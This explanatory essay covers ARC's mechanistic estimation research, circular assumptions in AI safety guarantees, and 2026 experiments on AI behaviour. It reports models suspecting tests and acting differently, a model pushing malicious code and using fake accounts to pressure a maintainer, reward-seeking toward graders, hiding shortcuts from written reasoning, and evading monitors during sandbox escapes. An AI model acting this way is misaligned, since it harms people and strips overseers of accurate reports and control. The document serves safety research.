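Instead, the explanation would contain the coefficients of a polynomial that approximates the network. The coefficients fit within the permitted length if the hidden layer is wide enough, and ARC believes that an explaining algorithm could learn them during training. The estimator then has to sum an infinite series built from them. In 2025, ARC could do this by brute force when the hidden layer was enormous compared with the input, and was looking for a faster method for smaller hidden layers.

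In June 2026, Winer wrote that ARC didn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use learned structure. He called good toy examples a priority and said that "continued failure will be a huge red flag".

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) also has a collection of very small trained networks, described in *AlgZoo*. Each has fewer than 1,500 parameters, while the largest AI systems have trillions. Crude mechanistic estimates are easy for such small networks. For example, if a network has to choose one of ten numbers, one can guess before any analysis that it will be right 10% of the time. Replying to a comment on his announcement, Christiano said that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining the AlgZoo models would be "a huge milestone".

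ARC started a public contest to improve its methods for random networks, offering at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimators (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). The warm-up round used networks with eight hidden layers, the depth at which ARC's most detailed method had fallen behind sampling. The contest has since moved to its next stage, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*.

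ARC's latest result, from December 4, 2026, concerns a stronger conjecture, that some mechanistic estimator always beats sampling rather than just matching it. The squared error of sampling is proportional to 1/N, so its sum over N = 1, 2, 3, … is infinite. ARC had conjectured that a mechanistic estimator could always keep the corresponding sum finite, which would make it faster than sampling by a logarithmic factor.

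Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model disproved this with a counterexample, as part of a collaboration between OpenAI and ARC. They also found estimators that achieve the speedup for several problems, including random logical formulas. The counterexample doesn't refute the original principle, which only requires an estimator to match sampling. But it rules out one precise version of a belief that Christiano had attributed to ARC earlier in the year, that mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on every problem.

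### Christiano's two bets

Christiano returned to lead ARC in 2026. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, and he sees ARC's work as a backup for that case. He says the plan rests mainly on two bets.

One bet, which its proponent considers very likely to be right, is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. When people simulate billiard balls or count prime numbers, the results often surprise them at first, but in nearly every case someone has eventually found an analysis that roughly agrees with them. If the bet is right, neural networks differ from other computations only in being far more complex.

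The other bet is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon. Mathematicians have discovered and explained thousands of phenomena by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated ones, and Christiano hopes that a similar search could find their explanations. He puts the chance of this at less than 50%.

The history of mathematics only weakly supports the second bet. People tend to notice and study patterns that they have some chance of understanding, while gradient descent keeps whatever improves a network's performance. Current AI systems are examples of phenomena that people have found but can't explain.

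Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. There are three such goals:

- finding explanations of trained networks automatically and efficiently;
- making this work for networks trained on real-world data;
- using the explanations to answer questions that are out of reach for sampling.

He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. He also thinks that if the plan fails, there is a good chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

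He uses chess to illustrate success. Given an explanation of two chess programs, an estimator should be able to predict how often one beats the other, using less computing time than playing the games would take. If one program sometimes chose to play badly, its estimated chance of winning would fall in those games, even though the explanation would never describe it as "not trying". Similarly, the estimated chance that investigators would later find something badly wrong should jump when an AI system starts trying to take over. This doesn't help if the AI could hide the takeover from any investigation.

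By contrast, Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted over the past year from mainly trying to fully understand how neural networks work towards research that could help with safety soon (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so developers need other ways to monitor them. This change in priorities isn't evidence that full explanations are impossible. ARC's explanations also don't have to make sense to people, because only the estimator has to use them.

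### Matolcsi's objections and ARC's replies

David Matolcsi worked at ARC as a theoretical researcher from October 2023 to January 2025 and left very sceptical of its plan. He says people at ARC usually gave the ambitious version a 10–20% chance of success, much higher than his own estimate. He doubts that every surprising mathematical fact has a short explanation, and he doubts even more that anyone can create a formal language for such explanations. But he is most concerned about facts that a network learns from its data.

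A language model given the word "Barack" predicts "Obama". The full reason lies in American history, which the network's weights can't contain, so ARC has to accept the pattern as a brute fact about the data. But if ARC may also accept "the model behaves well whenever we ask it to" as a brute fact, its explanations are useless for safety. Matolcsi saw no principled way to accept the first fact but not the second.

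Matolcsi also worried about how an explaining algorithm would allocate its compute. Suppose a network has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. An algorithm rewarded for deeper explanations might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory and never get to the part of the network that deceives people. In the version of the plan Matolcsi knew, the algorithm had limited compute, and its measure of quality was supposed to direct that compute to what mattered. He thought nobody knew how to define such a measure.

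Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its plan and now wants to explain everything that happens inside a purely computational system. When Matolcsi was writing, ARC was prepared to treat the value of a queen in chess as a brute fact. It now expects an estimator to work out how much losing a queen reduces a program's chance of winning. The explanation covers all the structure that the network has learned, so the algorithm doesn't have to decide which parts matter. The estimator handles random details that have no structure, and works through more of them when it has more time.

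Under the new plan, only facts about the outside world count as brute facts, and ARC prefers the simplest set of facts from which it can derive the network's performance. "Obama follows Barack" is simple and takes up a tiny part of a network, whereas "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself. Preferring simple facts should therefore lead ARC to look for the mechanism behind the good behaviour.

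This answers the question of where to draw the line, but it makes the task larger. Christiano acknowledges that the changes make the plan look much more ambitious, and that separating facts about the data from facts about the network still takes work. The preference for simple facts is also a simplicity prior, so the plan again relies on an assumption about which worlds are likely. Another ARC researcher agreed with Matolcsi that no realistic application to alignment can avoid the problem, because any model worth worrying about will have learned from real data.

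Winer argues that data and networks can be treated differently because training has optimised a network's weights to look good to people, perhaps by fooling them, whereas nobody has optimised nature this way. ARC can therefore learn from samples what users tend to ask, as long as it never relies on samples to judge the network. This argument seems reasonable for weather records or ordinary customer questions, but it is less convincing for text that other AI systems wrote or that someone planted to influence the model.

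Matolcsi raised a related problem about explanations that refer to goals. Most people expect a shop to have food because its staff are competent and want to keep the shelves full. If ARC accepts explanations of this kind, it might explain why the SmartVault's camera shows a diamond by saying that a competent AI wants it to show one. That explanation holds equally well whether the AI protects the diamond or tampers with the camera. Matolcsi also asked what happens if the AI builds another AI to do its job. Christiano agreed that nobody could then be sure of the new AI's goals, and said that ARC's plan is a way to align systems of the current kind, not a guarantee about every system those systems might build.

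### Terms that still need definitions

ARC has no general account of what "structure" is or how an explanation should represent it. Its best guess involves compression. AlphaZero, for example, learned board games by playing against itself, so a short program containing the rules, the learning algorithm and the random seed would reproduce its weights exactly, but running it would mean repeating the whole training. A longer program might produce the weights faster, and Winer suggests that an explanation could be a series of programs, each longer and faster than the one before.

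"Catastrophe" also needs a definition before anyone can estimate how often one occurs. Winer says ARC has recently spent very little time on what its systems should be aligned to, and calls this the most neglected part of its agenda. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* argues that nothing inside a network can settle this question, because whether an action serves people depends on what they meant, what they knew and who else it affects. An accurate estimator would still be valuable for harms everyone recognises, but someone has to describe those harms in a form a program can check.

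Even a good detector might miss a catastrophe that a clever system had disguised. To address this, ARC proposes mechanistic anomaly detection, which would flag an output that looks good for an unusual reason. In the SmartVault, it would flag a picture of a diamond if tampering had produced the picture. Winer says that nobody has turned this idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and that he can't explain how it would work. ARC has mostly set the idea aside while it tries to explain why networks perform well.

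## When an assumption already contains the conclusion

A developer can restrict a guarantee's scope to leave out exactly the cases in which the system fails. The guarantee is then true but worthless, because its assumption already contains the safety claim it should support.

Cryptographers have the same problem. Naor, in *On Cryptographic Assumptions and Challenges*, imagines a cryptographer who invents a scheme for signing messages. When a colleague asks what its security depends on, the inventor says it depends on the assumption that nobody who has seen many signed messages can produce a valid signature for a new one. That is hardly weaker than assuming the scheme is secure. Goldwasser and Kalai (2015), in *Cryptographic Assumptions*, complain that some newer assumptions are hard to separate from the schemes that use them. They recommend relying on problems that are hard whether or not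 anyone builds a scheme on them.

An assumption behind an alignment guarantee should pass four tests:

1. Some method could fail even if the assumption is true.
2. People can state the assumption without the word "safe" or an equivalent.
3. Evidence could count against it.
4. It still holds once a capable system acts on the world.

An assumption that passes all four may still be false, but it isn't just the conclusion in other words.

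### A controller with ten bad codes

A controller reads a six-digit code that describes the state of a chemical plant, then opens a valve or keeps it shut. If the code ends in 40417, a worker is inside the outlet pipe and the valve must stay shut, whatever the first digit is. The controller opens the valve for all ten of these codes, but acts correctly on the other 999,990 of the million possible codes.

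Suppose the developers test 10,000 different codes, chosen at random. Each bad code has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, so the probability that the tests miss all ten is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the developers would have to test about 260,000 codes. The example is small to keep the arithmetic easy. A computer could check the whole million, but nobody can check every conversation that a chatbot might have.

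After 10,000 clean tests, the developers can say with 95% confidence that the controller is wrong about fewer than 3 codes in 10,000. This is true, since the real error rate is 1 in 100,000. But to say that the controller has no defect, they need an assumption about the 990,000 codes they haven't tried.

### Applying the tests to an assumption

The assumption "the plant only produces codes that the controller gets right" would make any controller safe, even one that flips a coin. One can catch this quickly by replacing the method with a terrible one and checking whether the guarantee still holds. Sterkenburg and Grünwald similarly point out that if a learning problem assumes all labels are random, one could call any learner universal, but only because the problem is trivial.

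Many circular assumptions replace "safe" with a word such as "representative", "robust" or "intended". For example, "the tested codes are representative of the rest" sounds like a claim about sampling, but it restates the safety claim if it means that the controller must be right about the rest because it was right about the tested codes.

The theorem by Bengio and colleagues about trained predictors is a harder case. It assumes that dangerous networks are rare before training. This assumption contains the word "dangerous", but it isn't the same as the conclusion, because training could still make dangerous networks common. The reason for the assumption, that serious harm takes many coordinated errors, also makes sense without the word. That reason doesn't help with the controller, where a single wrong answer can kill someone, and Bengio and colleagues exclude harm from uncoordinated mistakes.

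Naor proposes judging assumptions by how easily people could show they are false, ideally through a public challenge. The assumption that factoring is hard does well, because anyone can check a solution by multiplying two numbers. But if only a tiny share ε of large numbers were easy to factor, a challenge with one random number would almost never reveal it. Naor's solution is to let the challenger pick from roughly 1/ε numbers. The controller's developers could similarly offer a prize for any code it gets wrong.

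Some assumptions can't be challenged this way. One of Naor's examples is the assumption that for every program that produces certain pairs of numbers, there is another that also outputs the secret exponent behind them. To refute it, someone would have to show that for at least one such program, no second program exists.

The assumption that an AI system behaves in use as it does in tests is also hard to refute. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) proves that if a system can detect signs that it is being tested, a finite set of behavioural tests may fail to distinguish a system that always complies from one that complies only when tested. Evidence against the assumption would then have to come from another source, such as the system's internal workings.

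An assumption can also be true when developers check it and later become false because of what the system does. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a customer a high interest rate because it expects them to default. The higher rate can make default more likely. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system can change which situations it meets even if the rules of its environment stay the same. A system may also have more options in deployment than it had in evaluation, which *Safety Cases* (2024) lists among the differences that could change its behaviour.

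The controller might open and shut the valve so often that the seals wear out and workers have to enter the pipe more often. If 1% of codes then end in 40417, the controller makes a dangerous mistake in one of every hundred decisions, a thousand times as often as we would expect from the random tests, although neither the controller nor the laws of physics have changed.

### The controller under a prior

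Under a uniform prior, the controller is as likely to be wrong as right about each untested code, so the expected number of errors is 495,000, even after 10,000 correct answers. This prior isn't circular, but it has the opposite fault of ruling out a useful guarantee for any controller. Evidence can also count against it, because if the right answers were random, a controller would have only a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ chance of getting 10,000 of them right.

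A simplicity prior gives a more definite answer, but the answer depends on which rule is shorter. Suppose 40417 has no special meaning and the controller has learned a pointless exception for codes ending in those digits. Describing the exception might take 30 bits, about 17 of them for the five digits. The sound rule doesn't need those bits, so the prior makes it about a billion (2³⁰) times more probable. But in the actual plant, the sound rule needs an exception to protect the worker. If that exception takes 30 bits, the prior makes the defective rule about a billion times more probable.

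"Shorter rules are likelier" passes the test of not mentioning safety. "The likeliest rule is the sound one" doesn't, and the guarantee needs both.

The 10,000 tests make little difference. A sound controller always passes them and the defective one passes 90% of the time, so someone who started with even odds would still put the chance of this defect at about 47.5%. Developers who want to be 99% sure that the controller doesn't have it need about 493,000 clean tests if they start out 10% sure, and about 213,000 if they start out 90% sure. If they start out 99% sure, they don't need any, because their prior already contains the conclusion.

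Assessors of self-driving cars face the same choice. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) compares prior beliefs of 10% and 90% that a car fails less than once in 10,000 miles, and notes that high initial confidence could make the necessary amount of testing feasible. Relying on that confidence is reasonable if it comes from earlier evidence, such as a similar car's record, but otherwise the developers are substituting their own opinion for the missing tests.

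### The controller under the other four choices

With a set of world models, the result depends on whether any of the models produces the bad codes. Suppose the engineers assume that nobody enters the pipe while the plant is running, so none of their models produces a code ending in 40417. A verifier checks the other 999,990 codes, finds no mistakes and proves that the probability of a dangerous opening is zero. The proof is correct, but it would have failed if the engineers had included the remaining ten codes. Their assumption isn't circular, since a bad controller could still fail under it and an entry log could refute it. But using the controller may make the assumption false, if worn seals force managers to send workers in while the plant is running.

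Under Christiano's standard, one coherent failure story is enough to reject the method. In this case, the training data contain no code ending in 40417, so a rule without the maintenance exception fits them perfectly. Training finds that rule because it is shorter, and the controller opens the valve on a worker. Nobody has to estimate the story's probability, and the 10,000 clean tests don't refute it.

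The developers could repair the method by adding codes with that ending to the training data. But there are 100,000 possible five-digit endings, and 10,000 random tests miss about 90,000 of them. The controller could have a similar defect on any ending the tests missed. The developers therefore need a reason to consider most of these defects implausible. Passing the tests isn't such a reason, because a controller with one of these defects would pass too.

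If an attacker planted the defect, a guarantee against a limited adversary may cover it. The backdoor defence described earlier would limit the defender's error to about 1.5% for a class of controllers with a VC dimension of 100 and a backdoor that affects one input in 100,000. But that proof requires a randomly chosen trigger. An attacker who chose 40417 because it means that someone is in the pipe didn't choose at random, so the limit doesn't apply.

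A limit on access works in a similar way. If an attacker can only send codes at random and the plant blocks them after 1,000 attempts, they have about a 1% chance of sending a bad one. If they can read the controller's program, they may need only one attempt.

For a guarantee over training processes, the developers could train 300 controllers by the same procedure with different random seeds. If 1% of runs produced the defect, the chance of seeing none in 300 would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if all 300 are free of it, the developers can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of runs produce it.

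This works only if testing would reveal the defect in a controller that had it. Testing each controller on its own random sample of 10,000 codes reveals the defect less than 10% of the time, which weakens the bound from 1% to about 10%. Using the same 10,000 codes for every controller is much worse, because the list has a 90% chance of containing none of the bad codes, in which case all 300 controllers would pass even if they all had the defect.

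When a side effect doesn't occur in a medical trial, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, how many patients they studied and for how long. Poor records can also hide what tests reveal. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers software that decides when a self-driving car should intervene. The software can intervene unnecessarily or miss a real danger. The paper shows that if a log doesn't distinguish these mistakes, assessors can draw dangerously optimistic conclusions from it, even when they try to use it cautiously.

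For each of the five choices, the table gives an assumption that has some content and a circular one that a developer might confuse with it.

| Choice | Assumption with content | Circular version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prior over worlds | Each extra bit halves a rule's probability | The likeliest rule is the sound one |
| Set of world models | Nobody enters the pipe while the plant is running | The plant never produces a code that the controller gets wrong |
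| No plausible failure story | Training doesn't add exceptions that no example requires | No failure story about a controller that passed its tests is plausible |
| Limited adversary | An attacker can try at most 1,000 random codes | An attacker can't find a bad code |
| Class of training processes | The next run uses the same procedure with a new random seed | Every controller that passes the tests is free of defects |

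### Who has to prove what

Sterkenburg and Grünwald think many of Wolpert's critics took on a burden of proof they could have refused in the dispute about uniform priors. These critics replied that the real distribution over worlds isn't uniform, but then had no way to justify a different one. Refusing the burden is reasonable in that debate, but it doesn't help a developer who wants to offer a guarantee. The controller's developers would still have to show that the sound rule is the shorter one.

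If developers use a set of world models, they have to show that the cases they left out can't happen, and a critic only has to find one that can. Under the standard based on failure stories, the critic has to offer a story first, but a single coherent one shifts the burden of proof to the developers.

For a guarantee against a limited adversary, the developers have to enforce the limits on access, but they can leave it to the public to test a hardness assumption by trying to break it. With retrained models, the developers have to show that their tests would have revealed the defect and that the next training run will resemble the earlier ones.

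Most of the burden therefore falls on developers, and outside assessors have begun to ask them to meet it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one framework half marks for outlining its assumptions, because the framework acknowledges that safety cases need many assumptions but doesn't spell them out. The paper suggests stating, for example, that an AI system and the model monitoring it don't collude. This assumption is a good candidate for the four tests, since it doesn't mention safety and a single case of collusion would refute it.

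Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise AI safety cases that rely on developers having found nothing wrong with a finished system. They contrast this with aerospace, where the case for safety rests on engineering decisions throughout development, with tests as only one part. For the controller, such a decision might be to fit a mechanical lock that keeps the valve shut whenever the pipe's hatch is open. The guarantee would then depend on the lock, which engineers can inspect, instead of on an assumption about untested codes.

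### Facts and acceptable risk

Many disagreements about these assumptions are about facts. People may disagree about whether workers enter the pipe while the plant is running, whether an attacker can read the program, how often training produces the defect, or which of two written rules is shorter in a given language. Each of these questions has a factual answer, even if nobody knows it yet.

Other disagreements are about how much risk to accept. Feakins and colleagues say a safety case has to show that a system is "acceptably safe", so someone has to decide what is acceptable. If codes arrive at random and the controller handles ten a day, it makes a dangerous mistake about once every 27 years. If it handles a million a day, it makes about ten a day. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about chatbots.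 If each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing harmful output, a chatbot that answers a million queries a day produces about one harmful output daily. The arithmetic doesn't determine whether one death in 27 years is too many, or whether 95% confidence is enough.

A seemingly technical dispute can be about acceptable risk. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compared methods for estimating the probability of rare outputs from small language models. Their own method usually did best when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when underestimates counted much more. Two people could therefore agree on every measurement and still recommend different methods, because one worries more about missed dangers and the other about false alarms.

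The word "plausible" in Christiano's standard can hide the same difference. An engineer who calls the story about the missing exception too far-fetched may mean that it is very improbable, or that its probability is low enough to accept. It helps to state the estimated probability and the acceptable limit separately. If one engineer puts the chance of this defect at 10% and another at 0.01%, they can settle the matter by testing the code 140417. If both put it at 1%, but only one would run the plant at that risk, they agree on the probability and still have to decide who sets the limit.

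## What experiments show about whether the assumptions hold

The assumptions behind a guarantee for a real AI system are harder to check than a controller's response to one code. But several experiments from 2026 provide evidence about three of them: that a model behaves the same way in use as in tests, that a given kind of training reliably produces a given kind of disposition, and that a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing.

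### Behaviour in tests and behaviour in use

Santos-Grueiro's theorem concerns systems that can detect signs of testing, and current models often suspect that they are being tested. When the UK government's AI Security Institute examined a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

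Suppose a model passes 10,000 tests but writes in 96% of them that it suspects a test. If it might act differently when it doesn't suspect one, only the other 400 tests are direct evidence of how it would behave then. From those 400, the developers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate when it doesn't suspect a test is below about 0.75%. If all 10,000 counted, the limit would be 0.03%. Fewer than 400 may count, because a model can suspect a test without writing that it does.

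The 96% figure doesn't mean that the model was faking in 96% of cases. The model may consider that it is being tested without believing it, and even if it does believe it, it may not behave differently. It may also suspect a test during ordinary use, and if it does so just as often, the tests resemble ordinary use in this respect. Developers need to know how much suspicion changes behaviour, which is harder to measure than how often the model is suspicious.

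Anthropic has tried to measure how often a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states reviews each transcript of a behavioural audit, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier Claude models. But as cheema (2026) argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

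In July 2026, during an AISI test of hacking ability, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model frequently reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. AISI (2026) found that telling the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not lower the attack rate.

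A model can therefore behave harmfully in the real world while mistakenly believing it is in a test, and correcting that belief may not stop the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Clean results deserve less trust, because newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays but also said more often that they were being tested. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

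These findings weaken guarantees that start from a prior and update it on test results. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to be safe, in which case it always passes, or unsafe, in which case it passes every test it recognises and half of the rest. If an unsafe model would recognise 96% of tests, it would pass 98% of them, and a hundred independent passes would reduce the probability that the model is unsafe from 50% to about 12%. If an unsafe model would recognise every test, the probability stays at 50% however many tests the model passes. A stronger model could therefore make the tests uninformative by recognising just the remaining 4%.

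Guarantees over training processes have the same weakness if developers support them by retraining a model many times and testing each copy, because all the copies may recognise the same tests. Christiano's standard becomes easier to defend, because a breaker can now tell a story in which a model distinguishes tests from use without having to argue that such an ability is plausible. A proof within a set of world models is less affected, as long as the verifier checks the system's actions and doesn't rely on its test results.

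### What training teaches a model to pursue

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers intend, or to do whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend, the two kinds of model behave identically, like the two reporters in the SmartVault example.

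In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues test a model for reward-seeking by changing what it believes about its grader. They train two copies of the model, each on a large set of invented documents. One set implies that the grader rewards task completion while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other implies the reverse. Both copies are then given the same task. The more their behaviour follows what their documents imply the grader prefers, the more reward-seeking the model is.

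The beliefs come from training rather than from a prompt, because a model might not believe an odd claim in a prompt or might see it as a test. In one of the paper's examples, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was told that what users wanted conflicted with what a grader wanted. It treated the conflict as a test and wrote its code the way the users wanted.

The main experiment tested OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, at several stages of one training run. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. In one task, the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. The table shows how often it broke the promise in about 300 attempts per condition.

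| Stage of training | Documents imply the grader rewards completion | Documents imply the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model that followed OpenAI's leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The late model kept its promise 91% of the time when it believed the grader wanted honesty, so a developer who saw only that condition might have called it honest.

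Both sets of documents made broken promises much less common than before, probably because they mention honesty so often, so the difference between the columns is more informative than either column alone. A similar trend appeared in matters with no moral content, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the late model sided with the grader more than the early model did, though the strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The preference changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers.

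Training a model to cheat made the effect much larger. The behaviour of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, shifted by an average of 33 percentage points towards the grader's supposed preference. A version that had learned to cheat on coding tests shifted by 86 points.

*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the procedure on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such effect. This was a project for a training course, and a null result on one model doesn't refute a finding about another. But it counts against the claim that reinforcement learning always makes models more reward-seeking. Both training runs fit the description "reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers", so anyone who offers a guarantee over a class of training processes has to find out which differences between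 the runs matter.

Repeating the same training procedure may produce different models. Zhong (2026), in *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, trained the same small model 60 times on the same prompts in the same order, and let it choose its own rewards. Some runs produced a model that claimed human feelings, one produced a "Party loyalist", and others produced strings of nonsense. Zhong calls it a toy project, and a fixed grader might make the runs much more alike by providing the external standard that self-reward lacks. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, looked for rules that connect an agent's training history to the goals it later pursues. They studied over 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in more than 250 unfamiliar environments.

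### Why traits spread during training

If researchers could predict which dispositions a training process favours, they wouldn't have to train and test hundreds of copies. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, proposes a framework for predicting them called Trait Selection Decomposition. It breaks down a change in how common a trait is into separate, measurable training pressures.

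The Price equation, which the biologist George Price devised for evolution, shows how a decomposition of this kind works. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026), a separate paper, applies it to language models:

*change in average trait = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄*

Here z measures how strongly an attempt shows the trait, w is the weight training gives the attempt, and w̄ is the average weight. The first term, selection, is positive if attempts with the trait tend to receive more weight. The second term, transmission, covers any change Δz in the trait itself as training passes it on.

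For example, suppose a model thinks about the grader in 10% of its attempts. These attempts earn an average reward of 0.8, and the others earn 0.5. If training weights each attempt by its reward and changes nothing else, the 10% share rises to 0.08 / 0.53, or about 15%, after one round. After ten rounds it is about 92%. Selection depends only on the correlation with reward, so a trait that doesn't raise reward can spread because it tends to occur alongside one that does, which biologists call hitchhiking.

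*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* tested the Price equation on a model learning to solve school mathematics problems. The traits were features of the model's internal activity at its twelfth layer. Training changed only later layers, so the same text always received the same trait score, and any change in the average had to come from selection. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether its average score rose or fell, but the size and course of the change differed between features. This seriously limits prediction, since the correlation can itself change during training. The Price equation holds for any population, so researchers can use it to account for each training step once they have measured its terms. To forecast the end of a long run, they would also need to know how those terms will change.

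"Toward a Science of RL Dynamics" predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as reward-seeking. As a simplified example, suppose developers have enough compute for 100,000 attempts. If they use them all in one environment, training can reinforce a trick specific to that environment up to 100,000 times. If they divide the attempts equally among 100 environments, training can reinforce each such trick at most 1,000 times. The strategy "work out what the grader rewards and do it" can still earn reward in all 100,000 attempts, provided that what the model learns about graders in one environment carries over to the others.

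Trying to do what the developers intend is also a general strategy, so varied training may favour it too. Variety can eliminate narrow tricks but can't distinguish between these two strategies while graders reward the intended behaviour. If the graders in five of the 100 environments are flawed, the reward-seeker scores higher in those five and at least as well elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues argue that the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong thing, adding more kinds of training data, may fail against reward-seeking.

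The results on o3 weaken a guarantee that simply assumes well-designed training produces well-meaning models. They strengthen the case for measuring selection during training and stating the guarantee in terms of what was measured. They affect ARC's matching sampling principle less, because it doesn't depend on what disposition training produces. The breaker in Christiano's game can use reward-seeking both to explain why training would favour a bad rule and as an example of training doing so.

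These findings may not carry over to stronger models. Developers now use much more reinforcement learning than they did for o3, and a model that understands its situation better can more easily work out what a grader checks. But released models go through safety training, which this o3 run left out. The measurement may also become less reliable, because a more capable model may notice that its new beliefs about graders fit badly with everything else it knows.

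### Whether written reasoning reveals what a model does

Models often write out their reasoning before they answer or act. If this text is a fair record of their reasoning, a monitor can read it and stop a harmful plan before the model carries it out. The models in Højmark and colleagues' study left some of their reasoning out. In tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two late versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. So in at least 7% of transcripts, the model took such actions without mentioning the grader.

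Training can make a model less likely to mention the shortcuts it takes. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for shortcuts, or reward hacks, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of cheating in the solutions became 26% more frequent. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end. Shortcuts not mentioned in the reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A developer who counted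 suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had more than halved, though a monitor that read every transcript carefully could still have caught nearly two thirds of the shortcuts.

In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant. This is fairly good evidence that the penalty caused the change, although it comes from one small run, not part of any released model. Google gives the result as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The result also suggests that a better assumption for a guarantee is that written reasoning reveals most shortcuts if nothing in training scores it. Developers can check their training records for such a penalty, and another experiment could disprove the assumption.

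That condition may not be enough for stronger models. AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any working, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can do more without writing depends less on writing out its plans, even if its training never discouraged it from revealing them.

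AISI also asked models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had difficulty sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. They were following explicit instructions, and AISI has no figures for how often models do this in ordinary use. Developers may also fail to notice the ability. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its written reasoning better than any other current model. Nobody knew this at its release, Cheng adds, because the benchmark that measures it didn't exist yet.

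If the reasoning is unreliable, a monitor can watch only what the model does. AISI tested this in simulations where a model tried to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can reach. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models and 32% for an unnamed newer model. The 45% excludes runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try, which made up 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, about 16% of runs there ended in an undetected escape. 凤凰网 also notes that AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and that the monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions.

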